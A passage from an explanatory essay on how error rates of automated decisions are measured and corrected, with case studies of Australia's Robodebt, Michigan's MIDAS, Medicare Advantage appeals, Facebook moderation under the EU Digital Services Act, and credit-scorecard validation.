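A period is a day for the online payments and an hour for the European cards, so the columns are not directly comparable. For the online payments, 1% of the limit is 0.02 points a day, the same small increase as in the agency's example, and allowing for it removes more than a third of the automation. Drift had less effect in a fourth test, on synthetic applications for bank accounts, where the software still handled 99.2% of cases at the highest setting. Deng had predicted that every case would go to human review at that setting,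 and reports the test as a failure.

Setting *L* too low can lead a company to approve automation wrongly. Deng simulated groups of transactions whose current error rate was slightly above the limit. When the company allowed for the correct amount of drift, it wrongly approved automation in at most about 4% of runs. With half the correct allowance, it did so in up to 61% of runs, and with no allowance, in up to almost 100%.

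Past data may not help much with the choice. When Deng tried to estimate drift from the earlier part of each dataset, the audits were so sparse that typical upper estimates were 8 to 16 times the error limit, which would rule out any automation. In practice, someone has to choose a number for drift, and a company that wants to spend less on analysts has a reason to choose a low one, much as the Board had a reason to count few errors.

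An allowance for gradual drift also doesn't suit a benefits office whose software changes when someone updates a rule or installs a new version. The software's error rate could jump overnight, and the previous month's audits would not measure the new rate. If the example agency restarted its audits after an update and found the same 2% error rate, it would need about seven days of audits to show that the rate was below 2.5%. Under Deng's framework, people should review every case in the meantime. But the agency's staff could review only about 2,100 of that week's 35,000 recommendations, so the other roughly 33,000 would have to wait or take effect without review.

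## Correlated error: one fault repeated across thousands of cases

A sampling audit might show that the example agency's error rate jumped after a software update, but the agency could not tell why from the rate alone. In software, the cause is often a single fault that affects every case of a certain kind. *Correlated errors* are wrong decisions that share a cause, such as a faulty rule or data field.

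Human officials make more varied mistakes. If a hundred caseworkers each decided 50 of the agency's 5,000 daily cases and typically got one wrong, one might overlook a medical certificate and another might add up a payslip incorrectly. As long as the mistakes were independent, the daily number of errors would stay between about 80 and 120 on 95% of days. A faulty rule in the software could raise it to thousands from one day to the next.

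The difference between AI systems and officials is one of degree, because officials also share training and manuals. Officials in the welfare offices that Simon described could misread a rule for one applicant after another. But a hundred caseworkers seldom all misread a rule in the same way at the same time, and one of them may notice that a colleague reads it differently.

### Finding the fault in the example agency

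Suppose half of the agency's 100 daily errors come from one fault, perhaps a field that records a one-off payment as monthly income. Over 200 working days, that fault produces 10,000 wrong decisions if nobody stops them. How soon a random sample of 300 cases a day would include one depends on how many cases the fault affects:

| Cases affected per day | Wrong decisions in 200 days | Chance that a day's sample includes at least one | Average wait for the first |
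|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | about 95% | 1 day |
| 10 | 2,000 | 46% | 2 days |
| 1 | 200 | 6% | 17 days |

The common fault would almost certainly appear in the sample on the first or second day. But each day's sample would include only about three of the affected cases, along with three unrelated errors, divided among ten reviewers. Each reviewer would see the fault about once every three or four days. It would look to her like an odd mistake in one file, and she would correct it and go on to the next file.

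If the reviewers corrected every affected case in their samples, they would fix about 600 of the 10,000 wrong decisions in 200 days, but the software would keep making the same mistake. To stop it, someone has to notice that the 600 cases have something in common, which is much easier if reviewers record why each recommendation was wrong as well as the correct outcome.

Courts also have difficulty telling an isolated mistake from a systematic one. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man because a database still listed a warrant that a court had withdrawn months earlier. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as an isolated mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy questions how the justices could be sure. One man's case contained little evidence about the rest of the database.

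### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australia's income support depends on what a recipient earns each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a program, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments using income figures that employers had reported to the tax office. Those figures often covered a whole year.

The overview of the Royal Commission's 2023 report on the program, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the method. The department compared the employer's figure with the income the recipient had declared and told her to explain any difference online. If she did not respond, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. If the average implied that she had been paid too much benefit in a fortnight, the department treated the excess as a debt.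 It could add a 10% penalty, take her tax refund and send debt collectors.

The average would be right for someone with a steady wage throughout the period. But suppose a recipient earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, truthfully declaring no earnings. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the department would conclude that she had hidden A$13,000.

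Before Robodebt, officials used mismatches in the data only as a reason to investigate. They picked about 20,000 files a year that had large discrepancies and very likely involved overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required her employers to supply pay details. Under Robodebt the recipient had to find the evidence herself, sometimes for work she had done five years earlier. The department wanted to involve as few staff as possible, and left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

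From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, about as many as the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. In 2015 pilots, around 60% of people had not responded, some probably because the letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

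The system could operate at this scale because compliance officers no longer investigated cases, but bringing a person back into the process did not fix the fault. In 2017 the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, according to an official summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The averaging rule did not change, and the government kept raising unlawful debts for more than two years.

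### The warnings about averaging

In 2014, before the program began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 an official there strongly advised against the plan. A briefing to ministers the following month said the proposal would need new legislation. But the version sent to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said the way officials assessed income would not change.

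Appeals also exposed the fault. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove that someone had been overpaid. The department followed the tribunal's instructions in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Correcting cases one by one could hardly affect the total. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts.

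Elizabeth Bundy, the manager of the department's appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling against averaging. The New Daily (2023) reports her explanation that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, although her staff had other work. Someone had already linked some of the cases, but the department did not act on this evidence of a shared fault. Bundy had sent the department's chief lawyer a summary of tribunal rulings on the program in April 2017, and an update in May included the key ruling and noted that there were no grounds for appeal.

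An outside investigation of the whole program also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report as proof that the program was lawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled his office, first by withholding the 2014 legal advice and then by falsely claiming that the program had changed since that advice.

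In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department used other evidence to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, when it could have defended averaging and obtained a ruling on it. It also sought advice from the government's Solicitor-General, who concluded in September that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt without evidence of steady earnings. In November the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and the court made a declaration to the same effect in another recipient's case.

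The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while preparing the proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct and said there was too little admissible evidence to refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution.

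The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended measures to make shared faults harder to ignore. It proposed a system to identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials' attention, along with a searchable public record of such decisions. It also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. Publication might have helped here, because a lawyer could see from a short description what was wrong with income averaging.

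### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MIDAS system also charged people with unemployment fraud when they did not answer online questionnaires that many had never seen. Lawsuits alleged that it relied on faulty assumptions as well. One, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, was that a worker had quit, and was therefore ineligible, whenever the employer said so, even if the employer had laid him off. People had to repay their benefits and pay a fine of four times that amount, plus interest.

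The system made about 50,000 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015, and also searched claims from the previous six years. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state had confirmed more than 20,000 of the fraud findings were false.

The system's 93% error rate applied only to findings that no person had reviewed, so the confirmed number of errors can be lower than 93% of all findings. If the confirmed errors all came from that group, it contained about 22,000 findings, and staff had taken part in the other 28,000 or so. At the 44% error rate for reviewed findings, about 12,000 of those would also be false, bringing the total to roughly 32,000. This rough estimate is close to the 35,000 or more people whom a lawyer for the plaintiffs expected to clear.

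Reviewers could have missed so many errors by checking only the file. If it contained an employer's claim that a worker had quit and no reply from the worker, the claim would seem consistent with the evidence. The reviewer would need to contact the worker to learn that he had never seen the questionnaire.

The state settled one federal lawsuit in 2017 and agreed to pay $20 million in another case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in October 2022. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that a judge gave final approval fifteen months later. The $20 million did not go to everyone the system had wrongly accused. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015, 17 months after the system began operating, could claim.

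### Citron's argument about cost

Someone who suspects a fault in the software may need an expert to examine it. In "Technological Due Process", Citron argues that American courts would probably refuse to require this under the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test, which weighs a safeguard's value against its cost. Examining complex code usually costs much more than one person's benefits are worth.

The calculation changes if the court counts everyone the software will affect. Suppose an expert would charge $100,000 to examine the example agency's software, and each wrong decision costs the recipient $1,000. For one recipient, the examination costs a hundred times what it could save. But if the expert finds the fault that produces 50 wrong decisions a day, and a programmer fixes it, the examination pays for itself in two working days. Over 200 days it prevents $10 million in losses. Even with a one-in-ten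 chance of finding the fault, the expected saving is $1 million.

Citron argues that a case-by-case test counts the whole cost of examining the software but only a tiny part of the benefit. She contrasts this with *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which nine students challenged their temporary suspensions from school. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to require full hearings, partly because schools would have to pay for one at every future suspension. A corrected program, by contrast, can decide the next million cases at almost no extra cost.

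*Goss* also suggests that courts could adopt her approach without a new test. If judges can count the cost of a safeguard in all future cases, they can count its benefits in those cases too.

Her argument assumes that somebody will correct the software. But an agency can lose a case, correct that one decision and keep the rule, as happened with Robodebt. If the examination has to be repeated because the software changes, the savings will also be smaller than a single payment of $100,000 suggests. And many faults can be found without an expert reading the code. Robodebt's averaging rule, for example, was a deliberate policy that government lawyers had questioned before the program began.

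Some faults come to light only when someone examines the system closely. *The Automated Administrative State*, a law review article, describes a lawsuit over software that Arkansas used in its Medicaid program. State officials admitted in court that they had missed errors the litigants found, and in many instances lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court ordered the state to stop using the system.

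### Why a shared fault can be easier to correct

Correlated errors are easier than scattered ones to look for before anyone gets hurt. A program that applies fixed rules treats identical files the same way, so a tester could have entered one imaginary recipient who worked for half the year and seen Robodebt calculate a debt the person did not owe. Testing one of 100 caseworkers with that file would reveal much less about what the other 99 would do. A system based on a language model may answer the same file differently on different attempts, so its testers would need to repeat the test, but they could do so thousands of times before launch.

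To find a fault, testers have to think of the right case or have enough old cases to include it by chance. If a fault affects one case in 5,000, they would need about 15,000 properly decided files for a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. They also need correct answers that do not come from the same faulty data. If the test file labels a one-off payment as monthly income, the software's wrong answer will look right.

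Robodebt's designers had such a test. In 2014 the Department of Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% of them differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but the department should have stopped the program until someone checked how large they were. It went ahead despite this warning.

Correlated errors can also be much faster to correct. If the example agency had made 10,000 unrelated mistakes in a million decisions, its ten reviewers would need more than 3,300 working days to reread every file. If the mistakes all came from one misread field, a programmer could fix the rule, find every case with that field and recalculate the payments, perhaps within days. The agency would still want people to check a sample of the corrections, since the repair could introduce a new fault.

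Recalculation works only if the agency has the right information. The Australian government knew whose debts were based on averaged income, but often didn't know what those people had earned each fortnight. It therefore repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and canceled A$1.751 billion in debts, including some that people may actually have owed.

By July 2017, the responsible minister knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families believed the program had contributed. The department had reviewed individual deaths, but those reviews did not lead it to examine the program as a whole.

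## Appeals: the record of content moderation and health insurance

Robodebt recipients who went to the tribunal often won, but almost nobody with an unlawful debt got that far. The share of errors that appeals correct depends on both rates:

share of errors corrected = share of wronged people who appeal × share of those who succeed

Suppose all of the example agency's 100 daily errors take effect, 5% of the people affected appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. The agency then corrects four errors a day and leaves 96 in place. Deciding every appeal correctly would raise the number corrected only to five, while doubling the number of people who appeal would raise it to eight, even with the success rate still at 80%.

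People who receive too much money because of an error will rarely appeal. If half of the agency's mistakes are of this kind, about 10% of the people who lost money would have to appeal for 5% of all mistakes to be appealed.

### Why a success rate does not reveal the error rate

The example agency loses four appeals out of five, but only 2% of its decisions are wrong. Another office might make 1,000 wrong decisions out of 5,000, with only 0.5% of the people affected appealing. It would also receive five appeals a day and lose four, although its error rate would be ten times as high.

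The success rate also depends on how many people appeal correct decisions. If 1% of the 4,900 people with correct decisions appealed and lost, the agency would receive 54 appeals a day and reverse four, or 7%, while still correcting 4% of its errors. The formula requires the success rate among wronged people who appealed, but an agency normally knows only the rate among everyone who appealed.

People decide whether to appeal partly by how strong their case is, which tends to push the success rate of appeals above the error rate of all decisions. But appealing also takes time, money and often help. If an agency makes most of its mistakes about people who have none of these, the people who appeal may have weaker cases than the people who don't.

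### Medicare Advantage denials

Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people. Nearly all their members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before they get certain expensive services, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organization KFF, analyzes the insurers' reports to the government. In 2024 the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Patients or others acting for them appealed 11.5% of the denials. The insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

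Multiplying the last two percentages shows that the insurers reversed about 9.3% of all their denials, or roughly 380,000. They upheld another 2.2% on appeal, and nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%. Even if the insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9% to 98%. A reversal may not mean that the first decision was unreasonable because, as KFF notes, the original request may have lacked the necessary documents.

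The trend suggests that many of the denials nobody appealed would also have been overturned on appeal. In 2019, patients appealed only 7.5% of denials. If those had been the strongest cases, the additional appeals since then should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen, but it stayed above 80% every year. The mix of denied services may also have changed, and the government didn't collect figures by type of service in those years.

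Appeal and reversal rates vary a lot between insurers. Patients appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of the denials it reconsidered, while Centene reversed 95.5%.

In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. Appeals over medical equipment, such as wheelchairs, succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 26.3% for ambulance transport. But people appealed only 1.5% of equipment denials, compared with 19.6% of ambulance denials. An ambulance denial was therefore about five times as likely to be reversed, even though ambulance appeals succeeded less than half as often.

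The plaintiffs suing Cigna over denials its doctors signed in batches allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denied claim. If that unproven figure is right, and wronged patients appeal no more often than others, appeals could correct at most one wrong denial in 500. An appeal rate well below Medicare Advantage's would not be surprising, since many of the disputed Cigna bills were small and the patients had already been treated.

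A patient who wins an appeal against a prior-authorization denial gets the treatment later than her doctor intended. KFF points out that the delay may harm her health, so reversing the denial may not undo its effects.

### From automated removal to internal appeal

Social media platforms handle far more appeals than any insurer. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to give users reasons for restricting a post or account, to offer a free internal appeal, and to publish figures on restrictions and appeals. It also lets users take a dispute to an outside body.

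Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how Facebook moderates posts and handles appeals. Software limits how fast an account can act, compares posts with a list of known violations, and uses AI to predict whether new posts break the rules. It may remove a post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a human reviewer. If Meta removes the post, the user can ask for another review. The DSA requires qualified staff to supervise these appeals and doesn't let platforms decide them by automated means alone. A user who loses can go to an outside dispute body or a court, and in some cases to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions.

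In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of users' content in the EU, 81% of them automatically. Users filed 2.25 million complaints about removals, and Meta restored 786,034 items. Users therefore appealed about 9.5% of removals and won about 35% of those appeals, and Meta restored about 3.3% of what it removed. These percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals.

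The rates differ greatly by policy:

| Reason for removal | Removals by software | Removals that users appealed | Appeals that users won | Removals that Meta restored after an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23.0% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
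| Spam | 99% | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All reasons | 81% | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Meta granted 94% of appeals over cybersecurity removals, but users appealed fewer than 3% of those removals. The appeals can't show whether the software that removes these posts is nearly always wrong or whether the few users who appealed did so because the mistake was obvious. Meta granted a far smaller share of appeals over bullying removals, yet it eventually restored a larger share of the posts it removed for bullying than of those it removed for cybersecurity.

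Account closures are even harder to interpret. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the same half-year, 97% of them automatically. Users appealed about 3.5% of the closures and won 23% of those appeals, which restored 861,537 accounts. Many of the closed accounts were probably fake, and someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each closure. The low appeal rate therefore doesn't show that genuine users gave up.

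Users can also appeal when they report a post and Meta leaves it up. They filed 1.94 million of these appeals about ordinary posts and other user content, and Meta then removed 190,252 items. People who saw a harmful post but didn't report it could not appeal.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users across all platforms have appealed 165 million decisions since the DSA took effect, and that the platforms have reversed 30% of them. TikTok relies on automation even more than Facebook does. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

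### Comparing appeals with a random sample

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company audits a sample of its removals to estimate precision, the share of removals that were correct. Two people may judge whether an item broke the rules, with a third settling any disagreement. Because the sample includes posts whose owners never complained, the estimate doesn't depend on who chose to appeal.

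Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for the share of removals that were correct, which was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Treating Facebook's 35% appeal success rate in the EU as its error rate would have overstated its errors more than threefold.

The sample also allows a rough estimate of the share of errors that appeals correct. If 10% of Facebook's 23.8 million EU removals were wrong, that would be about 2.4 million mistakes. Meta restored 786,034 items after appeals, about a third of that number. The comparison mixes a worldwide estimate with EU figures from an earlier period, and some of the restored posts may have broken the rules. Still, a third is much more than the example agency's 4%. Appealing on Facebook takes little effort, and the median decision on Facebook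 and Instagram complaints takes 0.9 hours, while a benefits recipient may need to find old payslips and wait months.

Meta reviews its own sample and has an interest in a high score, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. Even so, Meta estimates that it made more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the quarter, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article in the conservative Post Millennial. Meta prefers to describe these mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content produced, which can also be true when people post hundreds of billions of items.

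Meta's DSA report also gives the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed, which was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram. For users' content on Facebook alone, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. The software may make more mistakes in Italian than in English, or Italian speakers may appeal more often. Meta calls the measure only approximate, because some errors never lead to a reversal and some reversals don't correct an error.

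### What Meta changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that one or two of every ten removals the month before might have been mistakes. He blamed scanning for every kind of violation, which he said had "resulted in too many mistakes" (EMARKETER, *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*). Meta said it would focus its automated scanning on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud.

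By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claimed that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 75%. Meta probably achieved much of this by removing less. If the share of removals that were wrong fell from at most 20% to about 10%, better accuracy alone would have cut mistakes by about half at most. To reach 75%, Meta would also have had to halve the number of removals. This assumes that the US resembled the rest of the world, which Meta's figures don't establish.

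Removing fewer posts can leave more harmful ones up. Meta reported that the harmful share of the content people saw held steady in most categories in the third quarter of 2025. The share rose for nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed these increases largely to changes in how reviewers labeled the samples used to measure them.

The improvement was also vulnerable to a single fault. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Appeals could have restored some of those posts but not prevented the surge.

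In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced that newer AI systems would take over more enforcement wherever they consistently did better than the company's existing methods. In early tests, one system caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People will still make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. This resembles the proposal to let an algorithm decide first and bring in human experts on appeal, so people who never appeal will depend more on the software.

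By the middle of 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision had improved noticeably on Instagram since the first published figures but had hardly changed on Facebook.

The European Commission has provisionally found that Meta's system for appealing moderation decisions does not comply with the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. One of its objections was that users apparently could not explain their side or add evidence. A reviewer who sees only the post may repeat the first mistake if the post is a joke or quotation that makes sense only in context.

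### Outside review

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that settle disputes under the DSA. It accepts disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads, and users can submit them for free. Its decisions don't bind the platforms, which only have to engage with the process in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It could accept about half of them, and made just under 10,300 decisions. In 72% of those decisions, it never saw the disputed content because the platform did not supply it. When that happens, the body usually decides for the user by default. In the roughly 2,900 cases where it did review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

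A default decision gives the user a formal win without anyone examining the case. It may not lead to a remedy, and Appeals Centre Europe doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions. The problem is worst for people who have lost their accounts. More than 5,000 of their disputes were eligible, but the body received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in about a third of those.

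The process can work when a platform cooperates. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude photo despite blurring over the parts that Meta's rules prohibit. Appeals Centre Europe agreed, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. But decisions took 65 days on average, by which time a post about an election or a protest may no longer matter.

Appeals Centre Europe presents its 59% as a reason for users not to assume that the platform is right. That is sensible advice for someone who believes a decision was wrong. But like the insurers' 80.7%, the figure does not reliably estimate the overall error rate, because the disputed decisions are not a random sample. Organizations as well as individuals bring these disputes, and a group that campaigns against hate speech will naturally submit the posts it considers the clearest violations.

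The Oversight Board takes far fewer cases, and issued just over 50 decisions in 2023. Facebook removed about that many items in the EU every half minute in early 2025. The Board chooses cases that raise wider questions and recommends changes to Meta's rules and procedures. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and committed to carrying out 80% of them or exploring whether it could. One recommendation concerned notices to people whose posts Meta restricts after a government complains. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says that the rate at which Meta notified these users rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. The increase reached far more people than the Board could have helped one case at a time.

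### Douek's argument and Klonick's reply

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers wrongly imagine moderators as judges who apply rules to one post after another, and so try to hold platforms accountable by giving users more of the rights they would have in court. But platforms make too many decisions, too quickly, for this to work. In her view, the result is "accountability theater", a display of fairness that leaves the important choices unchanged. She wants regulators to examine the choices platforms make before any individual case arises, such as the level of certainty required before software removes a post.

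Facebook removed 19.3 million items automatically in the EU in six months. If better software or a stricter threshold had cut the share of wrong removals by one percentage point, Facebook would have made about 193,000 fewer mistakes. By comparison, after reviewing the content, Appeals Centre Europe overturned only about 300 removals in a year across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

Her argument is less convincing for internal appeals. Facebook restored 786,034 items, equal to 3.3% of its removals. Without appeals, its moderation would have had to be much more accurate to spare as many users a lasting mistake. Calling these appeals theater seems wrong, at least for the people who got their posts back.

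In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a 2023 reply in the Harvard Law Review Forum, Klonick argues that the model Douek attacks never existed. Douek attributes the model to eight works, including one by Klonick, who says Douek quotes them too narrowly. For example, Douek cites a passage from Rebecca MacKinnon's book *Consent of the Networked* that compares Facebook's staff to lawmakers and judges, but the surrounding text describes the automated software and review procedures that Douek says such accounts overlook.

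Much of this dispute is over who deserves credit for the idea, but Klonick also argues that individual decisions are parts of the system, so anyone who wants to understand the system has to study them too. She adds that presenting individual rights and systemic regulation as alternatives could weaken protections that users' advocates fought hard to win. She is also wary of Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation, because it would give the state more influence over online speech.

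The two approaches are compatible in principle. The DSA gives users individual appeals and also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create for society. A platform with limited money may still have to choose between hiring appeal reviewers and improving its software, and Douek's argument is strongest in that case. But someone who has lost an account she needs for her business can't wait for the software to improve.

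### Appeals as a source of information

Appeals can also help a platform find faults in its software. After launching an automated tool, Meta monitors how many users appeal the tool's decisions and how often they win. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate. They can recheck an entry on the list of known violations, send a sample of an AI tool's recent decisions to human reviewers, or withdraw the tool.

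This is especially useful for the matching software, because one mistaken entry can make it remove every copy of an innocent picture. If Meta deletes the entry after the first few successful appeals, it also protects people who would never have appealed. The formula at the start of this section leaves out that benefit, because it counts only the errors corrected for people who appeal.

Meta has not always acted on the results of appeals. In a case the Oversight Board decided in 2022, Meta had wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to a list of images for automatic removal, and its software removed the cartoon from many users' posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon on the list until the Board took up the case. Robodebt's averaging rule similarly stayed in use despite the tribunal's rulings.

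Outside bodies can also look for patterns. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases where the platform had left up a post reported as hate speech, and in 65% of the cases where it had removed a post under its rules on restricted goods. A platform can use these rates to decide where to look for mistakes first, but it would need a random sample of decisions to measure how common mistakes are.

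### Audits under the DSA

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Meta publishes the auditors' reports on Facebook and Instagram, and its responses to their findings, on its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* page. In the first audit reports, released in late 2024, auditors found that several platforms had failed to meet some of their duties.

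These audits test whether a platform meets its legal obligations, so an auditor can confirm that it sends notices and runs an appeal system without learning how many of its removals were wrong.

Platforms' own figures have become easier to compare. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) describes a common format that companies first had to use in early 2026. But a platform that reverses more of its decisions than its rivals may have worse software, more persistent users or fairer appeal reviewers. An auditor could separate these explanations by judging a random sample of each platform's removals without relying on the platform's own reviewers.

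## Credit scoring: checking the model and giving reasons for each refusal

A bank can check whether it was right to make a loan by seeing whether the borrower repays, whereas Meta has to ask more reviewers to check whether it was right to remove a post. Lenders could therefore test automated decisions decades before most other institutions made any.

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a loan officer usually read each application and often interviewed the applicant. In 1941 the economist David Durand compared records of good and bad installment loans and found that a few facts, such as how long a borrower had held his job, helped tell them apart. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company, now called FICO, that sold lenders scoring systems built on the same idea. Credit cards soon brought in more applications than loan officers could read.

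Today nobody at a large lender reads most ordinary applications. Instead, staff test the scoring model before and after the lender starts using it, compare approval rates between groups, and record cases where an officer departs from the score. The lender also gives refused applicants reasons for the decision.

### One application

Suppose Ana asks a bank for a $10,000 car loan. The bank's software gets her credit report from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders, and gives her points on a scorecard made up for this example. The bank accepts anyone with at least 180 points.

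| Factor | Possible points | Ana's points |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None 60, one 40, more 15 | 15 |
| Share of credit card limits in use | Under 30% 55, 30–70% 40, more 20 | 40 |
| Age of oldest account | Over 10 years 45, 3–10 years 35, less 20 | 45 |
| Time in current job | Over 5 years 40, 1–5 years 30, less 20 | 20 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | Up to one 30, more 15 | 30 |
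| Total | | 150 |

To set the points, statisticians take thousands of old loans and label each one good or bad, for example by whether the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. A method called logistic regression then estimates how much each fact raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds that a loan turns out good. Because logarithms add, the scorecard can add points. On this one, every 20 points double the odds:

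odds of repayment = 20 × 2^((score − 180)/20)

At 180 points, 20 borrowers repay for each one who defaults. At Ana's score of 150, about seven repay for each one who defaults, or roughly 88%. The bank still refuses everyone with that score, which can be profitable because it loses as much on one default as it earns on 20 good loans.

### Validating the scorecard

Before the bank scored Ana's application, someone should have looked for flaws in the scorecard. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how to do this in guidance known as SR 11-7. A third supervisor, the FDIC, adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

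Both versions recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the expertise to understand a model, the independence to judge it objectively, and the standing to get it changed. Robodebt's critics lacked that standing, so their warnings did not stop the program.

The validators first ask whether the design makes sense. If the bank built its scorecard on loans to homeowners, the scorecard may work badly for young renters. The validators then compare its predictions with what borrowers did, a step the guidance calls outcomes analysis. For 1,000 borrowers who scored about 180, the scorecard predicts around 48 defaults. The actual number could be 35 or 60 by chance, but 90 would mean the scorecard underestimated the risk.

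A scorecard can also misjudge how often borrowers will default but still rank them correctly by risk. In a recession, borrowers with 180 points may default twice as often as before and still default more often than those with 220. The bank can then keep the scorecard and raise the passing score. If borrowers with high and low scores default equally often, the bank needs a new scorecard.

Defaults take a year or more to appear, so banks also watch for changes in who is applying. A common measure is the population stability index, which sorts applicants into score bands and compares each band's current share, *a*, with its share when the bank built the model, *e*:

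index = sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

If the lowest of three score bands grew from 20% to 30% of applicants and the highest shrank from 30% to 20%, the index would be 0.08. Analysts conventionally investigate when it is above 0.1 and worry when it is above 0.25. The index can't detect when a scorecard becomes less accurate for the same kinds of applicants, so analysts still need to compare scores with defaults later.
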